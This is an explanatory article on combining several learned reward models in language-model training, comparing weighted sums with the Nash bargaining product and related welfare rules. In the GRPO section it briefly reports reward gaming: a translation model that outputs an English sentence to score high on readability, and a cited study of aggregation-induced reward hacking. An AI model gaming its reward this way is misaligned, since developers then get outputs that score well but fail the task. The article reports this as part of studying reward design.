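# Combining reward models by Nash bargaining and by multiplying rewards

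## Why is it hard to add up several learned rewards?

Developers often train one language model on several scores at once. One score may track how helpful the model's answers are and another how safe they are, or each score may represent the preferences of a different group of users. Training needs a single target, so developers have to combine the scores, and most use a weighted sum. A smaller body of work uses a rule from bargaining theory. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that parties who must settle on one outcome should choose the one that maximizes the product of their gains over some baseline. Here, a *party* is the objective or group of people that a score represents. The case for using Nash's rule in AI training rests on the fact that the scores' units are arbitrary.

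The scores come from people's choices. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard sequence. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good answers that people have written. Then they show annotators two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better, since judging two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. They fit a *reward model* to these choices, which is a learned function that gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the *policy*, which is the language model viewed as a rule that assigns probabilities to responses. This training makes high-scoring responses more likely, but penalises the policy for drifting away from the *reference policy*, the model as it stood before reward training. The penalty is needed because a reward model copies human judgement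 imperfectly, and a policy that drifts far enough will produce bad responses that score well. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and another 31,000 for reinforcement learning, and later recipes have many more stages.

### What the comparisons leave open

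Nearly all of these reward models rest on a formula named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. Then the probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ over y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%.

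The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 3 and 1 give the same 88% prediction as scores of 103 and 101, so no amount of comparison data could distinguish the two pairs. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that the added constant can even vary with the prompt, since adding any C(x) to every score for prompt x leaves the fit to the data unchanged. The zero point is therefore an arbitrary result of the fitting procedure, and a reward of zero doesn't mean "worthless", "acceptable" or anything else.

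The unit of a learned reward depends on how noisy the annotators were, even though a one-point lead always means 73% in the formula. One can derive Bradley–Terry by supposing that annotators perceive each score with some random error and pick whichever response looks better. The derivation in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) assumes that the spread of this error equals one, so a point of reward is a quantity of annotator noise. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) shows that doubling the noise is equivalent to halving every difference in reward, so a pair that annotators labelled correctly 90% of the time becomes one they label correctly 75% of the time. Liu, Shi and Sun describe models that represent the noise level with a reliability factor β, where P = σ(β(r₁ − r₂)). In these models, a careful annotator with a large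 β and a small difference in reward makes the same choices as a sloppy one with a small β and a large difference.

Within a single reward, noise in people's choices roughly measures how much better one option is, since people choose more consistently when the difference is large. This doesn't hold across rewards, because consistency also depends on how easy the difference is to see. Anybody can check whether an answer came as a bulleted list when the user asked for one. It is much harder to tell whether a paragraph of medical advice is subtly dangerous, so those labels may be close to random even though they matter far more. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that the problem is worse, because annotators also attend to some differences more than others and have habits, such as a liking for familiar formats or short answers. We cannot tell from their choices alone how much reflects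 the worth of a response and how much reflects attention or habit, and Bradley–Terry scores can perfectly fit choices made purely out of habit.

None of this causes much trouble until a second reward is added. With one reward, tripling every score has the same effect on training as cutting the drift penalty to a third, and developers tune that penalty anyway.

### The weighted sum

The usual way to train on several rewards R₁, …, Rₙ is to pick weights and maximise

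w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ.

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) describes combining the rewards into one number as the common practice. It is common because it replaces a problem that usually has no solution with one that existing software can already solve. The original problem is to find a policy that maximizes the expected value of every reward at once, where the expected value is the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses.

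Suppose developers can choose among three policies, with these expected rewards:

| Policy | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum | Sum after tripling safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | **12** | 16 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 11 | 21 |
| C | 1 | 8 | 9 | **25** |

The three pairs of rewards, (10, 2), (6, 5) and (1, 8), make up the *feasible set*: all the combinations of expected rewards that some available policy can reach. All three also lie on the *Pareto frontier*, the feasible combinations in which no reward can rise without another falling. A fourth policy at (5, 4) would be feasible but off the frontier, because B beats it on both counts. (A real feasible set is much richer. Tossing a coin between A and C for each prompt would already add the point (5.5, 5), which B edges out. The example leaves such mixtures aside.)

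With equal weights, policy A scores 12, B scores 11 and C scores 9. Multiplying every safety score by three reverses the order, even though the policies haven't changed. C then scores 25, B scores 21 and A scores 16.

Such a tripling could happen in practice. The safety reward would triple if its annotators became three times less noisy, so that they labeled a given pair correctly 95% of the time instead of 73%. A team could therefore move the final choice from the most helpful policy to the safest one by giving its safety annotators better instructions, even if nobody cared more about safety than before.

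Adding a constant, by contrast, does not change the ranking. If we add 100 to every safety score, the totals become 112, 111 and 109, in the same order as before. Constants that vary from prompt to prompt don't change the ranking either, since all three policies face the same prompts. Comparisons leave both the zero and the unit of a reward undetermined, but only the choice of unit affects how the sum ranks policies.

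The weights can correct for a change in scale. If safety scores triple, dividing the safety weight by three puts A back on top. The sum therefore isn't fundamentally broken, but each weight has to both convert units and express priorities, so setting both weights to 1 doesn't mean that a developer considers the two objectives equally important. In the example, with the helpfulness weight held at 1, the compromise policy B wins only if the safety weight is between 4/3 and 5/3. After the tripling, the range is 4/9 to 5/9. A developer couldn't find this range by reflecting on how much safety matters, and would have to train, look at the result, and adjust the weight.

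In practice, people add rewards together and tune the weight between them. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026), which adds a learned safety reward to the reward for a new task, reports that results depend heavily on this weight and that tuning is most delicate when the two scales differ a lot. The same problem is easier to see with hand-written rewards. One training set-up for tool use, reused in *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), scores the format of an answer from 0 to 1 and its correctness from −3 to 3. These hand-chosen ranges give correctness six times the weight of format, measured over the full span of each reward.

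Even if the rewards were in agreed units, adding them would let a surplus on one offset an equal shortfall on another. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one response has a 90% chance of beating a reference answer on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while a second has a 45% chance on one and 99% on the other. Converting those chances back into Bradley–Terry scores and adding them gives 4.39 for both responses. Most people who wanted an assistant with both qualities would choose the first response, because the second is more likely than not to lose to the reference on one of them, but the sum scores the two equally.

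### What happens in training

Many developers now train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt, the current policy generates a group of responses, and the reward model scores them. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes responses with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

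Normalising a single reward removes both its zero point and its unit. With several rewards, the usual practice is to add them first and normalise the total, which leaves differences in their spread uncorrected. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) show that a reward's correlation with the training signal grows with its spread. If two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their formula gives correlations of about 0.2 and 0.98, so the policy learns almost entirely from the second.

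Ichihara and colleagues also trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability scores varied more than the accuracy scores. For a Llama model with three billion parameters, GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60, and a separate judge model preferred the trained model's translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. Some outputs were no longer in Japanese. One was an English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability because it contained no difficult Japanese words. They got better translations by normalising each reward before adding them together.

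Adding rewards also loses information. Liu, Dong and colleagues consider two responses scored on two pass-or-fail tests, where one response fails both. They observe that GRPO reinforces the other response equally whether it passed one test or both, because normalising turns totals of (0, 1) and (0, 2) into the same pair of numbers. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that a fixed weighted sum can discard useful information when rewards differ in scale, variance or difficulty.

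Differences in units are only part of the trouble, because objectives also differ in difficulty. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier than another, training often keeps improving the easy one almost regardless of the weights. Lu and Jiang saw something similar when they trained models to solve mathematics problems correctly, concisely and clearly. On one small Qwen model, nearly every method of combining the rewards made answers shorter and clearer but less accurate. On a newer Qwen model, most methods improved all three, and only the plain weighted sum improved some objectives at the expense of others. How badly a sum behaves therefore depends a good deal on the model, and we can't expect a better rule for combining rewards to fix everything.

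Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* that developers should stop merging rewards before training. Their method trains a separate branch of the model for each reward, plus one shared branch for bad responses, and blends the branches when the model generates text. On science questions, it beat GRPO with summed rewards by 21 points with one small model, but by less than one point with a larger one. The blend still needs weights, and in the derivation behind the method each weight multiplies a reward, so the rewards' units still matter when the branches are blended.

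### Two ideas named after Nash

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) uses the Nash equilibrium, which is a separate idea from Nash bargaining. It replaces reward models with a *preference model*, which takes two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer the first. Two players each select a policy, and a player's payoff is the probability that people prefer its responses to the other player's. The method looks for the Nash equilibrium of this game, a pair of policies from which neither player can do better by switching alone. One benefit is that the preference model can represent circular preferences, where people prefer y₁ to y₂, y₂ to y₃ and y₃ to y₁, which no single score can do.

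In that game, whatever one player gains the other loses, and there are no separate rewards to trade off. Nash *bargaining* divides gains among parties who will all be affected by the same policy. It uses a separate reward for each party, and a baseline for measuring gains, to determine which point of the feasible set they should agree on.

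## How does the Nash bargaining solution work, and why do units not matter to it?

A bargaining problem consists of a feasible set and a *disagreement point*, written d, which is the level of each reward from which to count gains. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) had real negotiators in mind, such as an employer and a union, so d was what each side would get without a deal. Reward models don't negotiate, so a developer has to choose d. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, which translates game theory into reinforcement learning terms, Garrido-Merchán (2026) describes d as a fallback that designers must specify and usually leave implicit.

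Write uᵢ for the expected reward of party i and dᵢ for its disagreement level. The *Nash product* of a policy is

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ).

The *Nash bargaining solution* is the feasible point with the largest Nash product among those that leave no party below d. The restriction is necessary because two losses multiply to a positive number. Without it, a policy that scored 5 points below d on both rewards would have the same Nash product as one that scored 5 points above d on both.

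Here are the three policies from the previous section again, with d at (0, 0):

| Policy | Helpfulness | Safety | Product | Product after tripling safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 20 | 60 |
| B | 6 | 5 | **30** | **90** |
| C | 1 | 8 | 8 | 24 |

B wins both times because tripling the safety scores triples every product, which leaves their order unchanged. Under the plain sum, the same tripling changed the winner from A to C. Multiplying any reward by any positive number also preserves the order of the products, a property called *scale invariance*.

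Units do not matter as long as the baseline d is in the same units as the reward. *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (2026) proves this for a set-up in which each party's baseline is its average utility over the available options. Multiplying a party's utilities by c then multiplies both its baseline and its gain by c, so the best choice does not change. A baseline set as a fixed number in a configuration file would not scale this way unless it were zero.

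Developers can also mix policies by tossing a biased coin for each prompt. Suppose a share t of prompts goes to A and the rest to B. The expected rewards are then 6 + 4t for helpfulness and 5 − 3t for safety, and the product is

(6 + 4t)(5 − 3t) = 30 + 2t − 12t²,

which peaks at t = 1/12. So the best mix is 11/12 B and 1/12 A. It reaches about 6.33 on helpfulness and 4.75 on safety, for a product of 30.08, and bringing in C only lowers that. Tripling safety triples the whole expression and leaves the peak at 1/12.

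### Nash's four axioms

Many other formulas would also pick B. Nash justified the product by listing properties that a sensible settlement ought to have and proving that only the product rule has them all. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) sets out these properties in their modern form, as four axioms.

The first, *Pareto optimality*, requires the chosen point to lie on the Pareto frontier. The second, *symmetry*, requires the parties to receive equal utility if swapping them leaves the feasible set and d unchanged. Nash interpreted this as equal bargaining skill. For rewards, it means having no reason to favour one objective beyond what the feasible set and d already show.

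The third condition is scale invariance, which requires the rule to select the same outcome if we convert one party's utilities from u to au + b, where a > 0, and convert its disagreement level in the same way. Nash didn't list this as a separate assumption. He derived utilities from people's choices between lotteries, and if u fits those choices then so does au + b, so the numbers have no unit. Learned rewards do have a unit, which is set by annotator noise, but hardly anyone would want to use it to trade safety against helpfulness.

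The fourth axiom is *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. If the rule selects a point from a feasible set and some of the other points become unavailable, it must still select that point. Nash argued that two people who would agree on a bargain when everything was possible should be willing to agree on it after ruling out other bargains. In the example, deleting policy C shouldn't change a choice that didn't use C. Critics have attacked this axiom the most, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution replaces it with a condition about what should happen when the options improve.

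### Why only the product satisfies all four

To prove this for two parties, we must show that in any bargaining problem, any rule that obeys the axioms selects the feasible point z with the largest Nash product.

1. Rescale. By scale invariance, we may subtract d from every point and then divide each party's gains by its gain at z. This moves d to (0, 0) and z to (1, 1). In the example, z is the mix of A and B, so we divide helpfulness by 6.33 and safety by 4.75. Policy A lands at (1.58, 0.42), B at (0.95, 1.05) and C at (0.16, 1.68).

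2. Draw the line x + y = 2, which passes through (1, 1). No feasible point lies above it. Suppose one did, and call it (v₁, v₂). Mixing a small share δ of it into (1, 1) would give a feasible point with the product 1 + δ(v₁ + v₂ − 2) + δ²(v₁ − 1)(v₂ − 1). The middle term is positive and, for small enough δ, outweighs the last one. The product would then exceed 1, although z was supposed to have the largest product. In the example, the coordinates of A and of B add up to exactly 2, while those of C add up to 1.84.

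3. Replace the feasible set with the whole triangle under the line, with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The triangle is symmetric, so the rule must select a point with equal coordinates. Pareto optimality puts that point on the long edge, and the only candidate is (1, 1).

4. Go back to the real feasible set. It lies inside the triangle and contains (1, 1), so by independence of irrelevant alternatives the rule must still select (1, 1). Undoing the rescaling turns (1, 1) back into z.

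Nash drew a large square with one side along the line, instead of a triangle, to enclose points below d too. The lecture notes *Bargaining* also check the converse, that maximising the product satisfies all four axioms.

In the original units, the triangle runs from 12.67 on the helpfulness axis to 9.5 on the safety axis, and z is halfway along the edge between them. No policy comes close to either of those corners. The proof finds what the rule would choose from a set of policies, most of them hypothetical, and then uses the fourth axiom to apply that answer to the real ones. That step is probably the best one to challenge for anyone who doubts the conclusion.

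Step 2 requires a *convex* feasible set, meaning that every mixture of two feasible points is also feasible. If developers could use only the three pure policies, z would be B, and rescaling B to (1, 1) would put A at (1.67, 0.40). Those coordinates sum to 2.07, so A would lie above the line, outside the triangle. B would still have the largest product, but this proof would no longer show that the axioms require choosing it.

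Convexity also guarantees a unique solution. Two policies at (4, 1) and (1, 4) tie with a product of 4, while an even mix of them reaches (2.5, 2.5) and a product of 6.25. Kıbrıs gives the example of a couple who disagree about going to the park or the cinema and can always agree to toss a coin. Under the Nash product, such a mixture can score higher than both of the options in it, which it never does under a weighted sum. Mixing is not very unusual for language models, since a policy already draws its responses at random.

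### Weights that adjust themselves

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and taking logarithms doesn't change which point comes out largest. The Nash bargaining solution therefore also maximises

log(u₁ − d₁) + log(u₂ − d₂) + … + log(uₙ − dₙ).

If uᵢ changes by a small amount, this total changes by about that amount times 1/(uᵢ − dᵢ). So around any given policy, the Nash rule behaves like a weighted sum in which each reward's weight is one divided by its current gain. The rule therefore compares percentage changes in the gains, which don't depend on the rewards' units. Going from B to A raises the helpfulness gain by 67% and cuts the safety gain by 60%. This multiplies the product of the gains by 1.67 × 0.40, or about 0.67, so the rule prefers B.

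Tripling the safety scores makes any improvement in safety three times larger but cuts its weight, 1/(uᵢ − dᵢ), to a third, so the two effects cancel. At the best mix in the example, the weights are 1/6.33 for helpfulness and 1/4.75 for safety, so a point of safety counts for 4/3 of a point of helpfulness. After the tripling, it counts for 4/9. These values are the lower ends of the two ranges in which B beat the other policies under a weighted sum, where A and B have equal sums. The Nash rule derives the weights from the gains, so, as *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, designers needn't tune the relative scales of the rewards.

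The weights change during training, though. A reward that is 0.1 above its disagreement level has a weight of 10, and one that is 10 above has a weight of 0.1. The rule therefore gives the most weight to whichever reward has gained the least over its disagreement level, and reduces that weight as the reward improves.

The Nash solution can also change when a reward changes *shape*. Kıbrıs imagines the European Union and a candidate country negotiating a tariff t between 0 and 1, where the Union's payoff is 1 − t and the candidate's is t. They settle on 1/2, and doubling the Union's payoff doesn't change that. But if the candidate's payoff is the square root of t, the tariff falls to 1/3, which is worse for the candidate. The square root still ranks the tariffs in the same order, but it flattens out, so the last increases bring the candidate only a small percentage gain. Similarly, two reward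 models could rank every response identically and still lead to different policies under the Nash rule if one levelled off near the top. Squashing a reward into a fixed range with a curved function can therefore change the policy.

### Giving some parties more say

Priorities can't enter the Nash product as multipliers. Doubling the safety gain just doubles every product, which is the whole point of scale invariance. They enter as exponents instead:

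(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^pₙ.

Kıbrıs reports that rules of this form are the only ones that satisfy all of Nash's axioms except symmetry, and describes the exponents as bargaining power. If safety's exponent is twice helpfulness's, the best policy in the example changes from a mix of A and B to roughly three-quarters B and one-quarter C, which scores 4.78 on helpfulness and 5.73 on safety. Rescaling a reward still doesn't change the best policy, because it multiplies every product by the same constant. The exponents therefore only need to reflect priorities, while weights in a sum must also account for differences in units.

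Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use exponents for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. The parties are moral theories, and each theory's exponent is the person's credence in it. They point out that if one theory is listed twice and the person divides the credence between the copies, the outcome doesn't change. If every entry has an equal exponent, listing a theory twice can change the outcome. A team that added a second, nearly identical safety reward to a plain Nash product would in effect double safety's exponent and shift the model towards C, perhaps without noticing.

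### The sum, the product and the minimum

The sum and the product both belong to one family of rules, and so does a third rule that looks only at the worst-off party. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, use this family to combine the reward models of several groups of users. Writing gᵢ for the gain of party i, with all gains positive, the rule with parameter p ranks policies by

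( (g₁^p + … + gₙ^p) / n )^(1/p).

Setting p = 1 gives the ordinary average, which ranks policies as the sum does. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, the n-th root of the Nash product. As p falls towards minus infinity, only the smallest gain matters. Economists call this the *isoelastic* family, and mathematicians call the formula the power mean. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2020) describes the same family with the parameter α = 1 − p, so a larger α gives more weight to whoever has least.

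Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, gives simple examples of how the sum and the product differ. Under the sum, gains of 101 and 0 beat gains of 50 and 50, and gains of 2 and 6 tie with 4 and 4. The product favours 50 and 50 in the first case and 4 and 4 in the second, by 16 to 12. The product is closer to the sum than to the egalitarian rule, and *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian* proves formal versions of this claim. The product also restricts its inputs more than the sum does. Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury (2026) observe in *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* that geometric and power means only make sense if the expected rewards aren't negative, though a single outcome may be.

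Multiplying everyone's gains by the same positive number c makes the formula above c times as large for every policy. The ranking of policies stays the same for every value of p, so the whole family is invariant to a change of units that all the parties make together, such as a switch from dollars to cents.

Multiplying *one* party's gains by c is another matter. Its term changes from g^p to c^p × g^p, exactly as if somebody had given that party a weight of c^p. When p = 1, tripling a reward triples its weight. When p = −1, tripling a reward cuts its weight to a third. Only at p = 0, where c^p equals 1 whatever c is, does nothing happen. The winners among the three pure policies show the pattern (quadrupling avoids a tie that tripling would cause under the minimum):

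| Rule | Original scores | Safety × 4 | Both rewards × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | A | C | A |
| Product | B | B | B |
| Minimum | B | A | B |

Inflating the safety reward makes the choice safer under the sum but less safe under the minimum. If the safety scores are multiplied by four, A has 10 for helpfulness and 8 for safety, while B has 6 and 20. A's minimum is now 8 and B's is 6, so the minimum picks A, the less safe option. A team that switched from the sum to the minimum to protect safety would still have a choice that depends on arbitrary units, but the error would be in the opposite direction.

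Endriss gives the general result that, among rules that treat the parties alike and meet a few other mild conditions, the product is essentially the only one unaffected by rescaling each party's utility separately. The sum is essentially the only one unaffected by shifting each party's zero separately, which can change the product's result. In *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026) base the choice of rule on what we know about the parties' gains. If the gains share a common unit, we can use any rule in the isoelastic family, and we have to decide how much we dislike inequality. If they share no unit, we can use only the Nash product, with or without exponents.

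Shilov and colleagues study the "price of anarchy", the ratio of the best achievable welfare in a game to the welfare that self-interested players end up with. In their example, tripling one player's payoffs doesn't change how anyone plays, but it raises the ratio from 1.5 to 1.625 if welfare is the sum of the players' payoffs. If welfare is the product of their payoffs, the ratio stays at 2.25.

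### What if one party really does care more?

Nash's paper includes an example in which Bill and Jack own nine objects between them and can barter. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. By the utilities Nash assigned, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, but the two scales are arbitrary, so we can't conclude that Bill did better. If we multiply all of Jack's utilities by 11, the same barter still maximises the product of their gains, but maximising the sum would give Jack all nine objects.

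The product is clearly the more sensible rule if Jack's numbers are larger only because of the units they are written in. But it gives the same answer if the objects really do matter 11 times more to him, and this is the main objection to the product.

*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the objection with an example in which Alice and Bob have to split 100 tokens. Alice can exchange each token for a cent, and Bob can exchange each one for ten million dollars. The Nash bargaining solution over splits of the tokens gives them 50 each, so Alice gets 50 cents and the half a billion dollars that Bob could have got for her tokens is lost. The split would be the same whether the tokens were really worth a billion times more to Bob or he just measured their value in smaller units.

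Greaves and Cotton-Barratt run into the same difficulty with moral theories. If a person has equal credence in two theories that rank two options in opposite ways, and d is set at the worst option for each theory, the Nash bargaining solution is a fair coin toss. This holds even if the choice is trivial according to one theory and catastrophic according to the other. They see a tension between avoiding comparisons across theories and respecting the stakes, and they tentatively conclude that the bargaining approach is worse overall than at least one version of maximising expected value. Chen and Hooker object on grounds of fairness. Nash's proof assumes that we can't compare one party's utility with another's, and they say this arguably rules out the comparisons we need to judge whether an outcome is fair.

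The token case can be fixed while keeping the Nash rule. If Bob can pay Alice, the feasible set was missing the outcome where Bob takes every token and shares the money. With these *side payments*, the Nash bargaining solution gives each of them 500 million dollars. Nash had already noted that when both parties value money at a constant rate, they should make whichever trade creates the most total value and then use cash to split the profit equally. One commenter on the post thought half was too much for Alice, whose own tokens would fetch a dollar at most. Another doubted that utilities are comparable at all, and the author replied that Alice reveals a comparison by accepting Bob's price.

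Helpfulness and safety have no common currency. A transfer from one reward can't make up for a loss in the other, and no market reveals a rate of exchange between them. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) describes two views within bargaining theory: on one, utilities are meaningless numbers that only record choices, and on the other, they measure willingness to pay. Rewards learned from pairwise comparisons fit the first view. Their ranges partly reflect how consistent the annotators were, so treating a wider range as greater intensity would be a mistake. The product ignores the scale of each reward, but this loses no information about relative intensity, because none was available in this setting.

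This reply works well for rewards learned from separate comparison data sets, but badly for rewards that share a meaningful unit, such as costs in dollars or minutes of a user's time. It is also less convincing when the parties are groups of people. A question about wheelchair access may matter enormously to one group and hardly at all to another, even though the reward models don't record this difference. A developer who knew about it could raise the first group's exponent, but would have to learn about it from something other than the comparisons.

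The Nash product is not neutral between parties, even though it can be calculated without comparing their utilities. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* quotes a standard graduate textbook as saying that the Nash bargaining solution involves no comparison of utilities between people, which is true of its inputs. But the solution still trades one party's loss for another's gain at a fixed rate of one per cent for one per cent, and the size of a percentage depends on the zero point from which each party's utility is measured.

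## Why does the product depend on where zero is?

A percentage gain depends on the starting level. A ten-point rise doubles a reward of 10 but adds only 9% to a reward of 110. Since the Nash rule compares percentage changes, adding a constant to one reward can change which policy wins if the disagreement point d stays fixed. This property is called *shift dependence*.

The three policies from the earlier sections show it, with d at (0, 0) throughout:

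| Policy | Helpfulness, safety | Product | Product after adding 10 to helpfulness | Product after adding 10 to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 2 | 20 | 40 | **120** |
| B | 6, 5 | **30** | 80 | 90 |
| C | 1, 8 | 8 | **88** | 18 |

Both results look backwards, because raising every helpfulness score makes the least helpful policy win and raising every safety score makes the least safe one win. On the original scores, going from C to A multiplies helpfulness by ten. After 10 is added, the same move raises helpfulness from 11 to 20, which is less than double, while safety still falls by 75%, from 8 to 2. A reward that starts high can only rise by a small percentage, so the rule gives it little weight. Mixing policies by coin toss doesn't fix this. With 10 added to helpfulness, the best mixture is roughly three-quarters C and one-quarter B, and with 10 added to safety it is A on every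 prompt.

Such a shift can happen without anyone choosing it. Comparisons don't determine a reward's zero, so two teams could train on the same data, get equally good fits, and end up with different winners under the product. If the constant varies from prompt to prompt, the expected reward shifts by the constant's average. None of these shifts changes the winner under a weighted sum.

Nash's own theory also avoids this problem. There, d is the utility of a particular outcome, so adding 10 to a party's utility function raises its disagreement level by 10 as well. The gains in helpfulness stay at 10, 6 and 1, and B still wins. The problem arises when a developer enters d as a number, and multiplying raw rewards amounts to entering zero. The comparisons can't determine d. A developer who wants d to move with the reward has to define d in terms of something the reward model can score, such as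 the responses of a particular policy.

The position of d also determines which policies are eligible, since the rule excludes any policy that leaves a party below d. Subtracting 6 from the safety scores of 2, 5 and 8 gives −4, −1 and 2, so C wins as the only eligible policy. Subtracting 9 makes all three scores negative, so no policy is eligible.

### A large constant turns the product into the sum

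Nothing in the Bradley–Terry formula keeps scores positive, and the Nash product needs positive gains. The obvious repair is to add the same constant k to every reward, which is equivalent to setting every party's disagreement level at −k. With two parties, the product becomes

(u₁ + k)(u₂ + k) = u₁u₂ + k(u₁ + u₂) + k².

The k² is the same for every policy, so the rule now ranks policies by their old product plus k times the sum of their old rewards. Without the k², A scores 20 + 12k and B scores 30 + 11k. They tie at k = 10, and A wins for any larger k. C scores 8 + 9k and never wins.

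For any number of parties, the logarithm of the product is

log(u₁ + k) + … + log(uₙ + k) = n log k + log(1 + u₁/k) + … + log(1 + uₙ/k).

When k is much larger than the rewards, log(1 + u/k) is very close to u/k. The whole expression is then close to

n log k + (u₁ + … + uₙ)/k.

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, which leaves the plain sum divided by k. The largest term this approximation drops is −(u₁² + … + uₙ²)/(2k²), which favours balanced rewards over lopsided ones. As k grows, this term shrinks faster than the sum divided by k, so when k is large, balance only matters between policies whose sums are almost equal.

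If developers can mix policies, the shift from favouring a compromise to maximizing the sum is gradual. When a share t of prompts goes to A and the rest go to B, the best share is t = (k + 2)/24, which is 1/12 when k is 0 and 1/2 when k is 10. From k = 22 onwards, every prompt goes to A.

Adding different constants to different rewards implicitly weights them. By the same approximation, adding a large k₁ to one reward and a large k₂ to another makes the product rank options roughly by u₁/k₁ + u₂/k₂. For example, adding 100 to helpfulness and 50 to safety makes a point of safety count about twice as much as a point of helpfulness. The products are then 5,720 for A, 5,830 for B and 5,858 for C, so C wins. A weighted sum that counts safety double gives the same order, with totals of 14, 16 and 17.

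### A fixed constant makes the units matter again

Since the product drifts towards the sum, it also picks up the sum's dependence on units. This happens well before k is large. Here are the products with k = 5:

| Policy | 5 added to both rewards | Helpfulness tripled, then 5 added to both |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 × 7 = 105 | 35 × 7 = **245** |
| B | 11 × 10 = **110** | 23 × 10 = 230 |
| C | 6 × 13 = 78 | 8 × 13 = 104 |

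Tripling helpfulness changes the winner from B to A, which could never happen with d at zero. It happens here because 3u + 5 equals 3(u + 5/3). The outer 3 multiplies every policy's product and doesn't affect the ranking, but the constant added to u has fallen from 5 to 5/3, so changing the unit has in effect moved the zero. If the constant for helpfulness had also tripled, from 5 to 15, the products would have been 315 for A and 330 for B, and B would still have won.

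The order of two lines of code can therefore decide which model training produces. Tripling a score after adding 5 doesn't change the ranking, but tripling it before adding 5 may. With k = 100, the rule picks A on the original scores but C when the safety scores are tripled, which is also the worst behaviour of the sum.

A constant such as 5 is an amount of reward, measured in a unit that depends on annotator noise. If the unit changes, the constant has to change with it to keep the same meaning. This matters for approaches such as that of Zhong and colleagues, which can combine learned rewards by Nash welfare.

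### Could a better rule do without both?

The sum needs units and the product needs a zero. One might hope for a rule that needs neither, and economists have studied this problem for decades with people in place of rewards. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow looked for a rule that turns a list of individual rankings into one overall ranking. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, sets out the four conditions that Arrow imposed:

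- The rule produces a complete and consistent ranking whatever the individual rankings are.
- If everyone strictly prefers x to y, the overall ranking puts x above y.
- The overall ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x and y.
- Nobody is a *dictator*, meaning someone whose strict preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four when there are at least three options. Majority voting, for instance, fails consistency. Roberts gives the classic case of three people who rank three options x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y. Two prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

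Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, apply the same framework to concepts with several criteria, where each criterion takes the place of a voter. For example, how democratic a country is depends on its elections, its turnout and its protection of civil liberties. Rewards for helpfulness and safety can take the place of voters in the same way. A dictator would then be a reward whose slightest improvement outweighed any loss in the others.

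Arrow's theorem concerns rankings, but reward models produce numbers. The economist Amartya Sen extended the framework to numerical utilities in 1970 and found that numbers alone don't avoid the impossibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, cardinal utilities, which measure how strong a preference is, avoid it only if we can also compare them between people. If each party's utilities can be rescaled and shifted independently, no acceptable rule exists.

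We can see why by looking at two policies at a time. If A and B score 10 and 6 on helpfulness, dividing by 4 and subtracting 1.5 turns these scores into 1 and 0, and another choice of unit and zero turns them into 1,000 and 0. We can get any two numbers this way, as long as A's stays larger. A rule that ignores unit and zero must treat all these pairs alike, so it can use only the ranking of A above B, and Arrow's theorem applies.

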